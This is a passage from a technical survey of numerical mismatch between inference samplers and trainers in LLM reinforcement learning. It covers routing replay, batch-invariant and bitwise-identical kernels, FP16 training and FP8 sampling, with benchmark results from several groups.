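The Ling team drops these tokens because, they argue, mismatch can cause more mismatch. They state a theorem that, under certain conditions, the KL divergence between the engines grows by at least a constant factor with every training step. At 1% a step, it would double in about 70 steps. The ByteDance group proposed a similar feedback loop in September.

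The team compared the methods on Ring-mini-2.0, a model with 16.8 billion parameters. On the competition problems of AIME25, IcePop improved the initial score of 63% by over 14%, and its final score was a relative 6% higher than that of TIS. On Ring-1T itself, the gradient and the gap between the engines grew rapidly under plain GRPO, but IcePop kept both under control. *Every Step Evolves* acknowledges that numerical differences between the engines remain a "latent source of instability".

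A ratio is a poor guide to how much probability has moved, as Qi and colleagues argued when they introduced DPPO. KPop, a later method, responds to a similar concern. Yu and colleagues explain that it drops a token when the binary KL divergence between the engines exceeds a threshold. This divergence considers only two outcomes, the sampled token and anything else:

q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

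The formula shows the divergence in one of its two possible directions. A token with a probability of 0.01 in the sampler and 0.002 in the trainer has a ratio of 0.2, so IcePop drops it, but its binary divergence is only 0.008. A token with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.60 has a ratio of 0.63, which IcePop accepts, but its divergence is 0.33, so KPop would drop it before the first token.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes making several updates on each batch of rollouts and masking a whole response if its advantage is negative and the KL divergence between the policy that sampled it and the current policy is large. DeepSeek's developers reason that a model learns most from its own mistakes, but that mistakes it would now be unlikely to make can mislead it. If the sampler's logged probabilities are used for the old policy, the mask responds to numerical mismatch as well as to changes in the weights.

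According to the report, masking stabilised some otherwise unstable training runs. Qi and colleagues later tested minimal interventions and found that blocking some updates to tokens from unsuccessful responses was enough, which supports restricting the filter to those responses.

### Rollout routing replay

All these methods let the sampler and trainer use different experts and limit the resulting damage. Rollout routing replay, introduced by Ma and colleagues, instead makes the trainer use the sampler's experts.

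1. While the sampler processes the prompt and writes a response, it records which experts each router selected for every token. It does not record how strongly each expert counted.
2. The trainer runs the finished text through its own copy of the model. In each layer, the router computes a score u for every expert from the trainer's own values.
3. The trainer skips its own choice of the top experts and takes the recorded set S. It converts the scores of those experts into weights that add up to 1:

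 g_i = e^(u_i) / Σ e^(u_j), for i in S, where the sum runs over the experts in S.

4. It adds up the outputs of the recorded experts with these weights and computes the gradient as usual.

Suppose a layer uses two experts, and the sampler chose experts 3 and 5. In the trainer, expert 3 has a score of 2.00, expert 7 has 1.01 and expert 5 has 1.00. Without replay, the trainer would use experts 3 and 7. With replay, it uses 3 and 5, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. These weights depend on the trainer's scores, so the gradient reaches the router and can change the relative weights of experts 3 and 5. Copying the sampler's weights as well would match the engines more closely but would block that gradient.

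If the trainer makes several updates on a batch, it reuses the recorded experts both when it recomputes the old probabilities and during each update. The Qwen team's older form of replay recorded the experts chosen by the trainer, so it could not correct a difference between the inference engine and the trainer. With one update per batch, the older form has no effect, because the old and current weights are the same.

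The record is small. Each selection takes 2 bytes, and Qwen3-30B-A3B selects 8 experts in each of 48 layers, so a token needs 768 bytes, 1/128 of the space it takes in the sampler's attention cache. A batch of 2,048 responses at the maximum length of 32,768 tokens needs about 48 gigabytes, or 1.5 gigabytes on each of 32 machines. The sampler can store the record alongside its attention cache, so it doesn't have to process earlier turns again in a long conversation. In a ten-step test, training with the record took 3.45% more time per token.

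Ma and colleagues measured the effect on four models. The last two columns give the number of tokens per million whose probabilities differed by more than a factor of two.

| Model | Experts per layer | KL without replay | KL with replay | Large differences without replay | Large differences with replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 0.00137 | 0.00070 | 254 | 5.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 0.00406 | 0.00117 | 2,250 | 216 |
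| Mixtral-8x7B | 8 | 0.00103 | 0.00050 | 98 | 1.1 |
| Moonlight-16B-A3B | 64 | 0.00037 | 0.00019 | 17 | 0.7 |

In Qwen3-30B-A3B, replay removed about 98% of the large differences but only half of the KL divergence. This fits Yu and colleagues' finding that changes in the choice of experts mostly add large errors to those from ordinary rounding. Even without replay, Moonlight, another mixture-of-experts model, had a lower divergence than any dense Qwen3 model in the paper.

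After replay, the remaining mismatch is roughly that of a dense model. The experts' weights g still differ slightly, and the two engines still round differently everywhere else. At 0.0007 per token, the divergence adds up to 7 nats over a response of 10,000 tokens, or a factor of about 1,100 in the response's probability. Each training step in the speed test processed about 20 million tokens, so the two engines' probabilities would still differ by more than a factor of two for around 120 of them.

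### Training with replay

Ma and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B for 180 steps on mathematics problems. The table gives each run's best average score on four benchmarks and the step at which training collapsed, if it did.

| Model and updates per batch | GRPO | GRPO with TIS | GSPO | GRPO with replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, 1 update | 62.2, collapsed at 60 | 66.2, collapsed at 105 | not reported | 71.8 |
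| Base, 1 update | 61.7, collapsed at 105 | 69.2 | not reported | 70.7 |
| Fine-tuned, 8 updates | 48.8, collapsed at 120 | not reported | 66.8 | 68.1 |

The runs with one update per batch are the most informative, because in those runs replay can only affect differences between the engines. In the fine-tuned model's GRPO run, the share of tokens whose probabilities differed between the engines by more than a factor of two exceeded 10% after step 60. With replay, it stayed below 0.01%. Training also collapsed without replay and was stable with it for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and in a software engineering task, where the best score was 31.8% without replay and 38.6% with it.

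The smaller differences in score are less certain because each score comes from the best checkpoint of a single run. Adding TIS to replay lowered the best average score by 1.7 points for the fine-tuned model and 1.6 for the base model. Ma and colleagues conclude that TIS has little left to correct once the experts match.

They also tested whether damage to the router causes the collapse. They froze the router's weights and trained everything else, and the model still collapsed at about step 120. Collapse therefore does not require changes to the router's weights. It could still come from the two engines choosing different experts, which can happen even with a frozen router because its inputs differ between the engines.

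### Recorded experts and changing weights

The recorded experts are those the router selected with the old weights. As training changes the model, the router may select different ones. Zheng and colleagues had noted in their December study that both mismatch and stale weights change which experts are selected, which makes the two effects hard to separate in these models.

The problem is easiest to see in systems that pause a long response, update the model and then continue the response with the new weights. Before continuing, the sampler usually reprocesses the first part with the new weights, which can select different experts for that part. The trainer then needs the old record of experts for tokens in the first part, but tokens in the second part depend on the first part as the new experts processed it. One training pass cannot reproduce both. Ma and colleagues list three consistent solutions.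 The trainer can process the first part twice, which takes extra computation. The sampler can reuse the old experts when it reprocesses the text, which makes the engine more complicated, or it can keep its old attention cache, which may make the text worse.

In *Router Drift Control*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) make a more general objection to replay. An expert that a layer does not use for a token gets no direct gradient from that token. In the earlier example, expert 7 would receive a gradient if the trainer followed its own router, but with replay expert 5 receives one instead. Replay therefore changes which parts of the model learn from a response. Jin and colleagues call this a bias and prove that it can be nonzero, but the proof does not show how large it is in practice.

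Whether it is a bias also depends on the goal. Ma and colleagues consider it an advantage to train the experts that produced the response, because gradients to other experts add noise. When the weights are identical and the engines differ only in rounding, neither choice of experts is more correct. After several updates, Jin and colleagues have the stronger case, because the current router's choice is closer to the experts the model will use next.

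One way to address this problem is to update the record. According to Jin and colleagues, *PR2* (2026) introduces a method that predicts which experts the changed router would select. Their own method, Router Drift Control, lets the trainer choose its experts freely and drops the 8% of responses with the largest measured difference between the sampler's and the trainer's choices, comparing only responses of similar length. To measure the difference for a response, it calculates the share of selections that went to each expert in the sampler and in the trainer, takes the total variation between the two sets of shares in each layer, and averages the results over all layers. Opposite changes can cancel in this measure. For example, if one token moves from expert 3 to expert 5 and another moves from 5 to 3, the shares stay the same.

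Jin and colleagues tested the methods on Qwen3-30B-A3B with an FP8 sampler and a BF16 trainer. These are the averages of the best scores on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025:

| Training | GRPO | Replay | TIS | TIS with Router Drift Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 update per batch | 71.5 | 70.2 | 75.7 | 75.5 |
| 4 updates | 56.5 | 63.9 | 65.5 | 67.0 |
| 16 updates | 46.7 | 54.9 | 66.8 | 72.1 |
| Asynchronous | 57.1 | 60.9 | 59.9 | 65.4 |

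Filtering made no difference with one update per batch and helped most with 16 updates, as expected if it removes responses that the changing weights have made stale. In the asynchronous runs, plain GRPO collapsed after about 100 steps. Replay prevented a collapse in reward, but its KL divergence and gradient grew late in training and its accuracy fell. The experiment had no runs that combined replay with TIS, or TIS with the removal of a random 8% of responses, so the gain may not come entirely from choosing responses by their experts.

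With one update per batch, replay did no better than plain GRPO in these runs, whereas Ma and colleagues found that it prevented collapse and scored higher than TIS. The sampler's number format may explain the difference. Ma and colleagues appear to have sampled in BF16, since they give that format for the sampler's cache. An FP8 sampler introduces larger errors throughout the network, and matching the experts does not remove them. The Qwen team also used an FP8 sampler in its December experiments, where replay alone was not enough either.

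## Making the two engines agree bit for bit, September 2025 to 2026

Routing replay makes the two engines use the same experts, but they still round differently everywhere else. From September 2025, several groups tried to remove these rounding differences too, so that the trainer would compute bit for bit the same probabilities as the sampler. The mismatch ratio k is then 1 for every token, so no correction is needed.

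### Why one server gives different answers

At first, an inference engine could give different answers to the same prompt even at a temperature of 0, where it always picks the most likely token. Horace He explained why in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a Thinking Machines Lab blog post of September 2025. The lab gave Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at this temperature and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

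In the forward pass of a language model, the calculation that leads from the text to the probabilities, the order of additions normally doesn't depend on which GPU core finishes first. The lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times and got the same bits every time. People often blame parallel hardware for differences between runs because cores finish in an unpredictable order, which would change the order of additions if each core added its result to a shared total as it finished.

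The order of the additions changes because the kernels split their sums according to batch size, which depends on how busy the server is. The server as a whole is deterministic, since the same set of requests always gives the same results. But a user controls only one of those requests, so they see the output vary with the load.

### Fixing the order of addition

Batch-invariant kernels add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. In a standard transformer, only RMSNorm, matrix multiplication and attention add up long lists of numbers, so only these operations need new kernels.

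RMSNorm is the easiest operation to make batch-invariant. The kernel gives each token to one core, which computes the whole sum. When there are fewer tokens than cores, it leaves some cores idle, whereas an ordinary kernel would split each sum among several cores to keep them all busy.

A matrix-multiplication kernel divides the output into tiles, and each core computes a tile on its own. An output of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers has only 64 tiles of the usual 128 by 128, too few to keep a GPU busy, so ordinary libraries also split the sums within a tile. For small batches, they may switch to a different hardware instruction, which can add the numbers in a different order. The lab's kernel uses one configuration for every shape and is about 20% slower than cuBLAS, NVIDIA's own library.

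Attention is harder because its sums run over the earlier text, which the engine may process in several parts. Suppose a kernel reads text in blocks of 32 tokens, and 80 of the 128 tokens are already in the engine's cache. If the kernel handles the cached and new tokens separately, it needs three blocks for the 80 cached tokens and two for the 48 new ones. If all 128 were new, it would need only four blocks and add the numbers in a different order. Writing the new tokens into the cache first solves this, because the kernel then always reads one continuous text.

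During generation, the kernel must also split a long text among cores. Ordinary kernels choose the number of pieces to suit the load, for example splitting a text of 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of the pieces instead. If the size is 256, it always splits that text into three pieces of 256 tokens and one of 232, whatever else is in the batch.

With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but generation was slower. On one GPU, Qwen3-8B took 26 seconds to write 1,000 short texts with ordinary vLLM, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version, and 42 seconds after the lab improved the attention kernel.

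Thinking Machines Lab then changed its trainer to match the sampler exactly and compared three training runs of Qwen2.5-VL Instruct 8B on mathematics problems, with responses of up to 4,096 tokens. Without any correction, the reward collapsed at around step 318, and the KL divergence between the engines spiked at the same time. With importance weighting, training was smooth, and the divergence stayed near 0.001 apart from occasional spikes. With exact agreement, training was also smooth, and the divergence was 0 throughout. The experiment supports the view that the mismatch caused the collapse, though with only one run per setting. It gives no evidence that exact agreement trains a better model than importance weighting.

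### Reproducible but still mismatched

An engine that always repeats its own results can still produce different results from another engine. In the sentence about a competition problem, if both engines were deterministic, the word "that" would have a probability of 0.500 in the sampler and 0.437 in the trainer on every run.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), published later that September, describes how SGLang's developers adopted the batch-invariant kernels and adapted other parts of the engine to them. One part was chunked prefill, which reads long prompts in chunks of, say, 8,192 tokens. Suppose two prompts of 6,000 tokens arrive together, and attention needs pieces of 2,048. The first chunk would take all of the first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second, cutting the second prompt 144 tokens into its second piece. The position of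 that cut depends on the length of the other prompt, so SGLang now moves it back to the nearest multiple of 2,048. The developers also seeded the random choice of tokens, so that sampling at a temperature above 0 gives repeatable rollouts.

They combined this with slime, a reinforcement learning library, and two training runs of Qwen3-8B produced identical curves. The backward pass, which computes the gradient, had to be deterministic, so they had to replace FlashAttention 3 with the older FlashAttention 2 in the trainer. LMSYS still listed true on-policy training as future work. A run like this could still collapse from the mismatch, but it would do so at the same step every time, which helps with debugging.

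The two engines can also agree bit for bit even when training isn't reproducible. If the backward pass varies slightly, two training runs will drift apart, but within each run the trainer can still assign every token exactly the probability that the sampler did.

### Sharing the forward pass

For the probabilities to agree, every step of the forward pass must give the same bits in both engines. The engines must add numbers in the same order, and the simplest way to ensure this is to use the same kernels. They must also convert between FP32 and BF16 at the same points. Ke and colleagues cite work from August 2026 in which Ashwinee Panda matched these conversions in RoPE and SwiGLU as part of making the log probabilities identical. Attention must split the text the same way whether it processes one new token during generation or a complete response during training.

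The trainer also needs a backward pass, which inference kernels usually lack. This pass only has to compute the derivative of the function that the forward kernels evaluate. The sampler never computes gradients, so there are none to match bit for bit.

In November 2025 the developers of vLLM and TorchTitan, PyTorch's training library, showed an open-source run that met these conditions. They checked every kernel that the two programs called in the forward pass, as vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes. They had TorchTitan use vLLM's batch-invariant kernels, including the fused ones for SwiGLU and RMSNorm, and wrote a backward pass for each. They then trained Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K for 100 steps, with the sampler and trainer taking turns on one machine. The KL divergence was exactly 0, and the reward rose faster and higher than in a run whose sampler used different kernels.

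However, the bitwise run was 2.4 times slower, so any advantage it had per step might disappear when the runs are compared by time. Part of the slowdown came from having to switch off torch.compile, PyTorch's tool for fusing and speeding up code, in both programs. The developers also disliked having two copies of the model's code, one in each program, because any small change to either could break the agreement.

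TorchTitan's reinforcement learning code later moved to a single model definition for training and inference. PyTorch's *torch.compile for TorchTitan RL* (2026) reports that compiling the whole training loop then cut a GSM8K run with Qwen3-0.6B from 446 seconds to 70. The baseline was the same code uncompiled, so the result does not show how the speed compares with that of an ordinary pair of engines.

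SGLang reached exact agreement in the same month as vLLM. LMSYS (2025) announced a KL divergence of exactly 0 in Miles, a library built on slime. Miles used the batch-invariant kernels, FlashAttention 3, the matrix library DeepGEMM and torch.compile.

### Different numbers of GPUs

Batch-invariant kernels are not enough when the two engines divide the model differently. The sampler often splits each matrix across several GPUs to generate faster, while an FSDP trainer computes each multiplication on one. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to particular layers. Tensor parallelism splits some matrices by columns, so each GPU computes complete sums for its share of the outputs, and the number of GPUs doesn't affect the result. It splits others by rows, including the last matrix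 in each attention and feed-forward block, so each GPU computes only part of every sum and the GPUs have to combine their totals.

Take eight partial products, a₁ to a₈. One GPU normally adds them from left to right. Two GPUs compute

(a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄) + (a₅ + a₆ + a₇ + a₈),

which can round differently. Tree-based invariant kernels always add in pairs:

((a₁ + a₂) + (a₃ + a₄)) + ((a₅ + a₆) + (a₇ + a₈)).

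One GPU can do all seven additions. Two GPUs can each add half of the numbers and then combine their sums in the last addition, and four can each start by adding one pair. The additions are the same in every case, so the result is the same.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on 12 setups, combining 1, 2, 4 or 8 GPUs with three batch sizes and sampling with fixed random seeds. Ordinary BF16 inference with Qwen3-8B gave an average of 12 different responses per AIME 2024 problem, one for each setup. Batch-invariant kernels alone reduced the average to 7.87. They removed the effect of batch size on one or two GPUs but not on four or eight, which would give 1 + 1 + 3 + 3 = 8 different responses per problem. With the tree-based kernels added, all 12 setups gave the same response.

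The kernels also eliminated the difference between vLLM on four GPUs and FSDP. In GRPO training of Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K, the model solved 73% of problems at the first attempt when the two engines agreed exactly, 68% with batch-invariant kernels alone and 60% with neither. Zhang and colleagues say their method enables true on-policy training "at scale for the first time", but this test used a small model on four GPUs.

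The tree slows the kernel, which has to keep more intermediate totals. For large batches, the BF16 matrix multiplication reached 63% of the speed of cuBLAS. Generating text with Qwen3-8B on four GPUs took 22 to 63% longer than usual. The batch-invariant kernels accounted for 10 to 33 percentage points of that increase, and the tree for the rest. The kernels are unoptimised, and Zhang and colleagues expect to make them faster.

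### A sampler built from the trainer's code

The first vLLM and TorchTitan run brought the sampler's kernels into the trainer. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* describes VeXact, a new sampler written around the trainer's model code instead. VeXact runs the same Hugging Face model implementation as the FSDP trainer, and the trainer loads VeXact's kernels when it starts, so there is only one version of the model to maintain.

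VeXact builds on Thinking Machines Lab's kernels and adds batch-invariant versions of RMSNorm, batched matrix multiplication and the expert layers of mixture-of-experts models. It leaves attention unsplit, which is slow for long texts, but recovers some speed by reading prompts in chunks and using CUDA graphs, which launch many kernels with a single command. It can also spread a model over several GPUs by giving each one whole layers, so each sum is still computed on a single GPU. The program is about as long as nano-vLLM, a minimal version of vLLM, so researchers can change it easily. verl released VeXact in May 2026.

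VeXact is a research tool for comparing training with and without the mismatch. Ke and colleagues built a similar backend for their own comparison, also from the Hugging Face code and Thinking Machines Lab's kernels. A production system has to generate much faster than either. According to the VeXact paper, DeepSeek-V4's developers reduced the overhead of batch invariance with a dual-kernel strategy for attention and a set of optimisations for matrix multiplication. The paper cites DeepSeek-V4 and the tree-based kernels as proof that batch-invariant kernels can be fast in large-scale training. This overstates the case for the tree-based kernels, judging by their measured speed.

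### Speed and coverage in 2026

The most detailed measurement of the overhead in a complete training system comes from IsoExec, which vLLM published in August 2026. It connects vLLM and Megatron in the SkyRL library through an "execution contract". For each part of the model, the contract specifies the kernel and the settings that affect rounding, separately for training, reading a prompt and generating. Each engine computes a fingerprint of its contract, and the system compares the fingerprints. It runs only on GPU counts for which the kernels have been shown to agree. IsoExec uses a fixed tree of additions like that of Zhang and colleagues, and it combines the experts' outputs in the order the router chose them, regardless of which GPU each expert is on.

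Some newer models need more than a fixed order of addition. Gated DeltaNet, which replaces ordinary attention in many layers of the Qwen3.5 models, keeps a running summary of the text and updates it with each token. Samplers perform these updates one at a time during generation, but trainers use a different algorithm that processes tokens in chunks. The two algorithms are mathematically equal, yet they round so differently that the outputs of a single layer differed by as much as 0.25. IsoExec's developers compared ways of making them agree, with the time per layer as a multiple of the ordinary, mismatched arrangement:

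| Method | Training | Reading a prompt | Generating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chunks everywhere | 1.00 | 1.00 | 36.6 |
| One token at a time everywhere | 4.42 | 4.31 | 1.00 |
| IsoExec's method | 1.43 | 1.67 | 1.38 |

Their method first computes the summary at the start of every chunk, then processes the chunks in parallel, token by token within each. During generation, it updates the summary after each token and recomputes it with the chunked computation at the end of each chunk. TorchTitan's developers had earlier used the token-by-token algorithm for every forward pass. According to vLLM, those developers reported that this made training two to three times slower on mathematics and about five times slower on a task where the model operates a computer terminal.

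The published costs measure different things, so they do not form a clean trend:

| System | What the developers timed | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025 | Generation, Qwen3-8B | 62% |
| SGLang (LMSYS), September 2025 | Generation, Qwen3-8B, two fastest attention libraries | 34% on average |
| vLLM and TorchTitan, November 2025 | Training run, Qwen3-1.7B | 140% |
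| Zhang and colleagues, November 2025 | Generation, Qwen3-8B on four GPUs | 22 to 63% |
| IsoExec (vLLM), August 2026 | Training step, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25% |

The first and last rows for complete training, 140% and 25%, matter most to someone planning a run. IsoExec achieved the 25% figure on a much larger and more complicated model, with generation taking 31% longer and weight updates 19% longer. Its baseline was the fastest synchronous setup the developers tried. Exact agreement can also save some work, since the trainer can use the sampler's logged probabilities instead of recomputing them. The claim that exact agreement is too slow for real training was fair in 2025 but is much weaker now.

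Whether bitwise agreement is worth the extra time depends on the run. IsoExec did not noticeably improve the reward over 50 steps, but a benefit could still appear later, since the uncorrected run at Thinking Machines Lab collapsed only after about 300. Zhang and colleagues saw a clear gain within 20 steps. The hardware may explain part of the difference. IsoExec ran on H100s, while Zhang and colleagues used L40S cards, which belong to the same generation as the L20 cards on which the ByteDance group had found a larger mismatch than on H20s. The vLLM project cites a more extreme case, a training run of GLM-5.2 by the company Fireworks. The KL divergence was about 0.013, clipping discarded roughly 45% of the tokens, and the reward collapsed at around step 20. With bitwise agreement, clipping discarded no tokens and training stayed stable, which would justify 25% more time for a run like that.

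Exact agreement still takes separate work for each kind of model and hardware. SGLang's first deterministic mode covered only dense models. IsoExec's developers have applied it to four models, from a dense one to a mixture of experts with Gated DeltaNet, but had to test each part of the calculation before adding it to the contract. Support for NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs, sparse attention and experts in FP8 is still to come. The guarantee covers only what the contract lists, and vLLM reports the remaining difference in log probabilities over the whole model as below a threshold, not as zero. Thinking Machines Lab warns that the same code can also give different results on a different GPU or version of PyTorch, so both engines need matching hardware and software.

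Agreement at identical weights does not remove policy lag. The vLLM and TorchTitan run avoided lag by making the sampler and trainer wait for each other, which its developers say is uncommon in large-scale training.

Aligning only part of the calculation adds far less overhead, and it was enough to prevent collapse in the runs by Ke and colleagues. Keeping FP32 intermediates in all three places they had identified added 5 to 11% to the trainer's computing time, and keeping them only for RoPE and the normalisation just before it added 0.9 to 2%.

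## Changing the number format: FP16 training and low-bit sampling, October 2025 to 2026

Bitwise agreement needs special kernels and usually slows training. In October 2025, Qi and colleagues proposed a much simpler change, running both engines in FP16 instead of BF16. Other groups instead lowered the sampler's precision to 8-bit and 4-bit formats, which generate text faster but increase the numerical mismatch between the engines.

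### Finer rounding

Qi and colleagues argue that BF16 is the root cause of the mismatch. In FP16 the two engines still add numbers in different orders and round in different places, but three extra mantissa bits make the rounding steps eight times finer, so the results should stay closer together. Qi and colleagues expect the outputs to be identical more often, but this is less certain, since totals that round in different directions still end up one step apart.

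Developers had adopted BF16 for its range. Qi and colleagues reply that reinforcement learning needs less range than pretraining does, because pretraining has already settled how large the weights and activations are. Gradients remain a problem, since many are too small for FP16. A gradient of 10⁻⁸, for example, is below the smallest positive FP16 number, about 6 × 10⁻⁸, and rounds to zero. Loss scaling, an established technique, prevents this:

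1. The trainer multiplies the loss by a large number S, such as 65,536.
2. The backward pass computes gradients from the scaled loss, so every gradient is S times larger. The example becomes 0.00066, which FP16 can store.
3. The trainer checks the gradients for infinities. If it finds any, S was too large, so the trainer skips the update and lowers S.
4. Otherwise, it divides the gradients by S in a more precise format and updates the weights. After a long stretch without infinities, it raises S again.

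All the GPUs have to synchronize S before each update, which complicates large systems and helped make BF16 popular. But the common training libraries already include loss scaling, so switching to FP16 takes only a few lines of code.

Qi and colleagues first measured the mismatch without any training. They sampled 32 responses to each problem from two mathematics competitions with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, then computed the probabilities of the same tokens in the training engine DeepSpeed. The two engines' probabilities for single tokens agreed more closely in FP16 than in BF16. For whole responses, the log of the ratio between the engines' probabilities grew with length in BF16, and was about 24 times smaller in FP16. FP16's rounding steps are eight times finer than BF16's, which shrinks random errors in δ by a factor of about 8 and their negative mean, which depends on the variance,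 by about 64. The total for a response contains both, so a 24-fold reduction is roughly what finer rounding should achieve.

### A test that a sound algorithm should pass

Ordinary training sets make it hard to judge an algorithm. If accuracy stops rising at 60%, the algorithm may be at fault, or the remaining problems may be too hard for the model. Qi and colleagues therefore built a "sanity test". They had the same 1.5-billion-parameter model answer each problem in the MATH dataset 40 times, and kept the 1,460 problems that it solved between 20% and 80% of the time. (The later tests of DPPO used a set of the same size for the same model.)

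The model can already solve every problem in this set, so training only has to make its correct answers more likely. The set also gives GRPO a steady signal. A group of eight responses has an 83% chance of containing both successes and failures if the model solves the problem 20% of the time, and a 99% chance if it solves it 50% of the time. A sound algorithm should therefore approach 100% accuracy, and the paper suggests a pass mark of 95%. A failure strongly suggests a flaw in the method, but a pass proves little about other tasks because the model could have memorised the 1,460 problems.

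Each batch contained eight responses to each of 64 problems, and the trainer made four updates on it. The group ran the test in two libraries, verl and Oat, to rule out faults in one program. In BF16, ordinary GRPO peaked at 73% in verl and 84% in Oat, then collapsed. Token-level TIS raised the peaks to 82% and 88% but only delayed the collapse. GSPO trained stably for longer than TIS, although it doesn't use the sampler's probabilities. Sequence-level MIS avoided collapse but did not rise above 95%.

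In FP16, a plain policy gradient with the exact, uncapped ratio for the whole response beat every BF16 method. FP16 training reached 99%. GRPO, GSPO and the corrected versions performed almost identically in FP16, as one would expect if little mismatch remained to correct.

In every BF16 run that collapsed, the mismatch grew beforehand, until one engine gave some tokens a probability near 1 and the other gave them one near 0. Qi and colleagues suggest using this growth as an early warning, but they do not establish what causes it.

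They then repeated the comparison outside the sanity test:

- With LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains small matrices added to them, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B collapsed after about 600 steps in BF16. In FP16 it stayed stable.
- OctoThinker-3B, a descendant of Llama, became unstable after about 150 steps in BF16 but not in FP16.
- A dense model with 14 billion parameters, trained with DAPO, gained reward much faster in FP16 and scored higher on AIME 2024.
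- The mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base was more stable and more accurate in FP16 with each of three algorithms.

The results cover several model families and both dense and mixture-of-experts designs, but the tasks were all mathematics.

### The deployment gap

Correcting the gradient does not close the deployment gap that Qi and colleagues identified, because training tunes the weights for the trainer's distribution p, while users receive text from the sampler's distribution q. For rewards between 0 and 1, the average reward under p and q can differ by as much as the total variation between the two distributions of whole responses. If that total variation is 0.05, a model that averages 0.95 under p could average as little as 0.90 under q. A more precise format can narrow this gap by bringing q closer to p.

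The paper's evidence is the BF16 run with sequence-level MIS, whose best score on AIME 2024 was 34%, compared with 39% for FP16. But the two runs followed different gradients, and MIS also discards data and uses noisy importance weights, so the five-point difference doesn't isolate the deployment gap. Scoring the same trained weights on both engines would measure that gap directly.

The number format had made little difference to the model's scores before reinforcement learning, so the gap was probably small at the start of training. It could become large in a run whose mismatch keeps growing.

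### Is BF16 the root cause?

A mismatch needs both a difference in the calculation and rounding coarse enough to magnify it. Two BF16 engines agree exactly if they perform the same operations in the same order, as Zhang and colleagues showed with their tree-based kernels. Changing the number format to reduce rounding error is easier than removing the differences in calculation, but it does not fix a bug or a wrongly applied temperature. Even in FP16, Qi and colleagues saw occasional spikes in the mismatch when they used verl.

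FP16 also cannot represent values above about 66,000, and activations in a very large model may exceed that limit. Qi and colleagues acknowledge this risk but expect engineers to solve it, since others have trained large models in FP8. In *QaRL*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the trainer's master weights in FP16 with dynamic loss scaling, and the gradients became invalid, which did not happen in BF16. Mixed-precision training usually keeps the master weights in FP32, so the failure may have come from storing them in FP16 rather than from FP16 arithmetic in general.

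With a BF16 trainer, Qi and colleagues found that training lasted longer as they raised the sampler's precision. An FP32 sampler prevented collapse but generated text nearly three times more slowly. If the two engines make independent errors of similar size, removing the sampler's errors only halves the variance of δ, so a moderate reduction in mismatch may be enough to prevent collapse. Of the combinations tested, FP16 in both engines gave the smallest mismatch and the best training, and it ran at full speed.

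Hugging Face's *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* (2026) tests combinations of formats on a much simpler task. The model, Qwen3-0.6B, loses one point of reward for every token it writes, so the best policy is to end the response immediately. A working algorithm should learn this within 100 steps.

| Trainer's weights | Trainer's arithmetic | Sampler | Learning rate | Learned the task |
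|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | BF16 | BF16 | 10⁻⁶ | yes |
| FP32 | FP32 | BF16 | 10⁻⁶ | no |
| FP32 | FP32 | BF16 | 10⁻⁵ | yes |
| FP32 | FP32 | FP32 | 10⁻⁶ | yes |
| BF16 | BF16 | BF16 | 10⁻⁶ | no |
| BF16 | BF16 | BF16 | 10⁻⁵ | yes |
| FP16 | FP16 | FP16 | 10⁻⁶ | yes |

The setup in the fifth row fails because rounding erases small weight updates, a problem unrelated to mismatch. An update of 10⁻⁶ to a weight of 1 is far smaller than a BF16 step, so the trainer rounds the new weight back to 1. FP32 weights accumulate such updates until their sum is large enough to affect the sampler.

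The second row is a real mismatch, which Hugging Face traced to clipping. The training program uses bypass, so the mismatch enters the clipped ratio. The developers split the logarithm of this ratio into the change since the rollout, as it would be measured in BF16, and a term β, the difference between FP32 and BF16 arithmetic on the current weights. A large enough β pushes a token past the clipping limit before the model has learned anything, which Hugging Face calls "phantom clipping".

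At the fifth step, 17.2% of the tokens were outside the clipping bounds only because of β, and 0.4% because the model had changed. The developers then tried two changes to the failing run. The model learned the task when they removed β from the ratio and kept the FP32 gradient, and also when they kept β but widened the clipping range so far that no token reached its bounds. These results are good evidence that clipping caused this run to fail.

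The failure applies mainly to bypass, since recomputation keeps the mismatch out of the clipped ratio. This may also be why FP32 in only one engine did harm here but helped in the tests by Qi and colleagues, whose GRPO recomputes the old probabilities. Hugging Face ranks FP16 in both engines as the best remedy, but its experiments support matching the formats more than FP16 itself, since BF16 arithmetic in both engines also worked when the weights were FP32. Hugging Face also cites an NVIDIA report on the Megatron trainer, according to which FP16 can be more stable in reinforcement learning under some settings.

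### Sampling in eight bits

If generation takes 70% of each training step, a sampler that is 44% faster makes the whole step about 27% faster. Low-bit formats speed up sampling because the GPU moves fewer bytes and can multiply lower-precision numbers more quickly.

FP8 usually means E4M3, a format with four exponent bits and three mantissa bits. Its largest value is 448, and its values just above 1 are 0.125 apart, 16 times the spacing in BF16. To fit the weights into this range, the engine divides each block of them by a scaling factor. If the largest weight in a block is 2.24, the factor is 2.24/448 = 0.005. A weight of 0.83 then becomes 166, which rounds to 160, the nearest FP8 number, so the engine calculates with 160 × 0.005 = 0.80.

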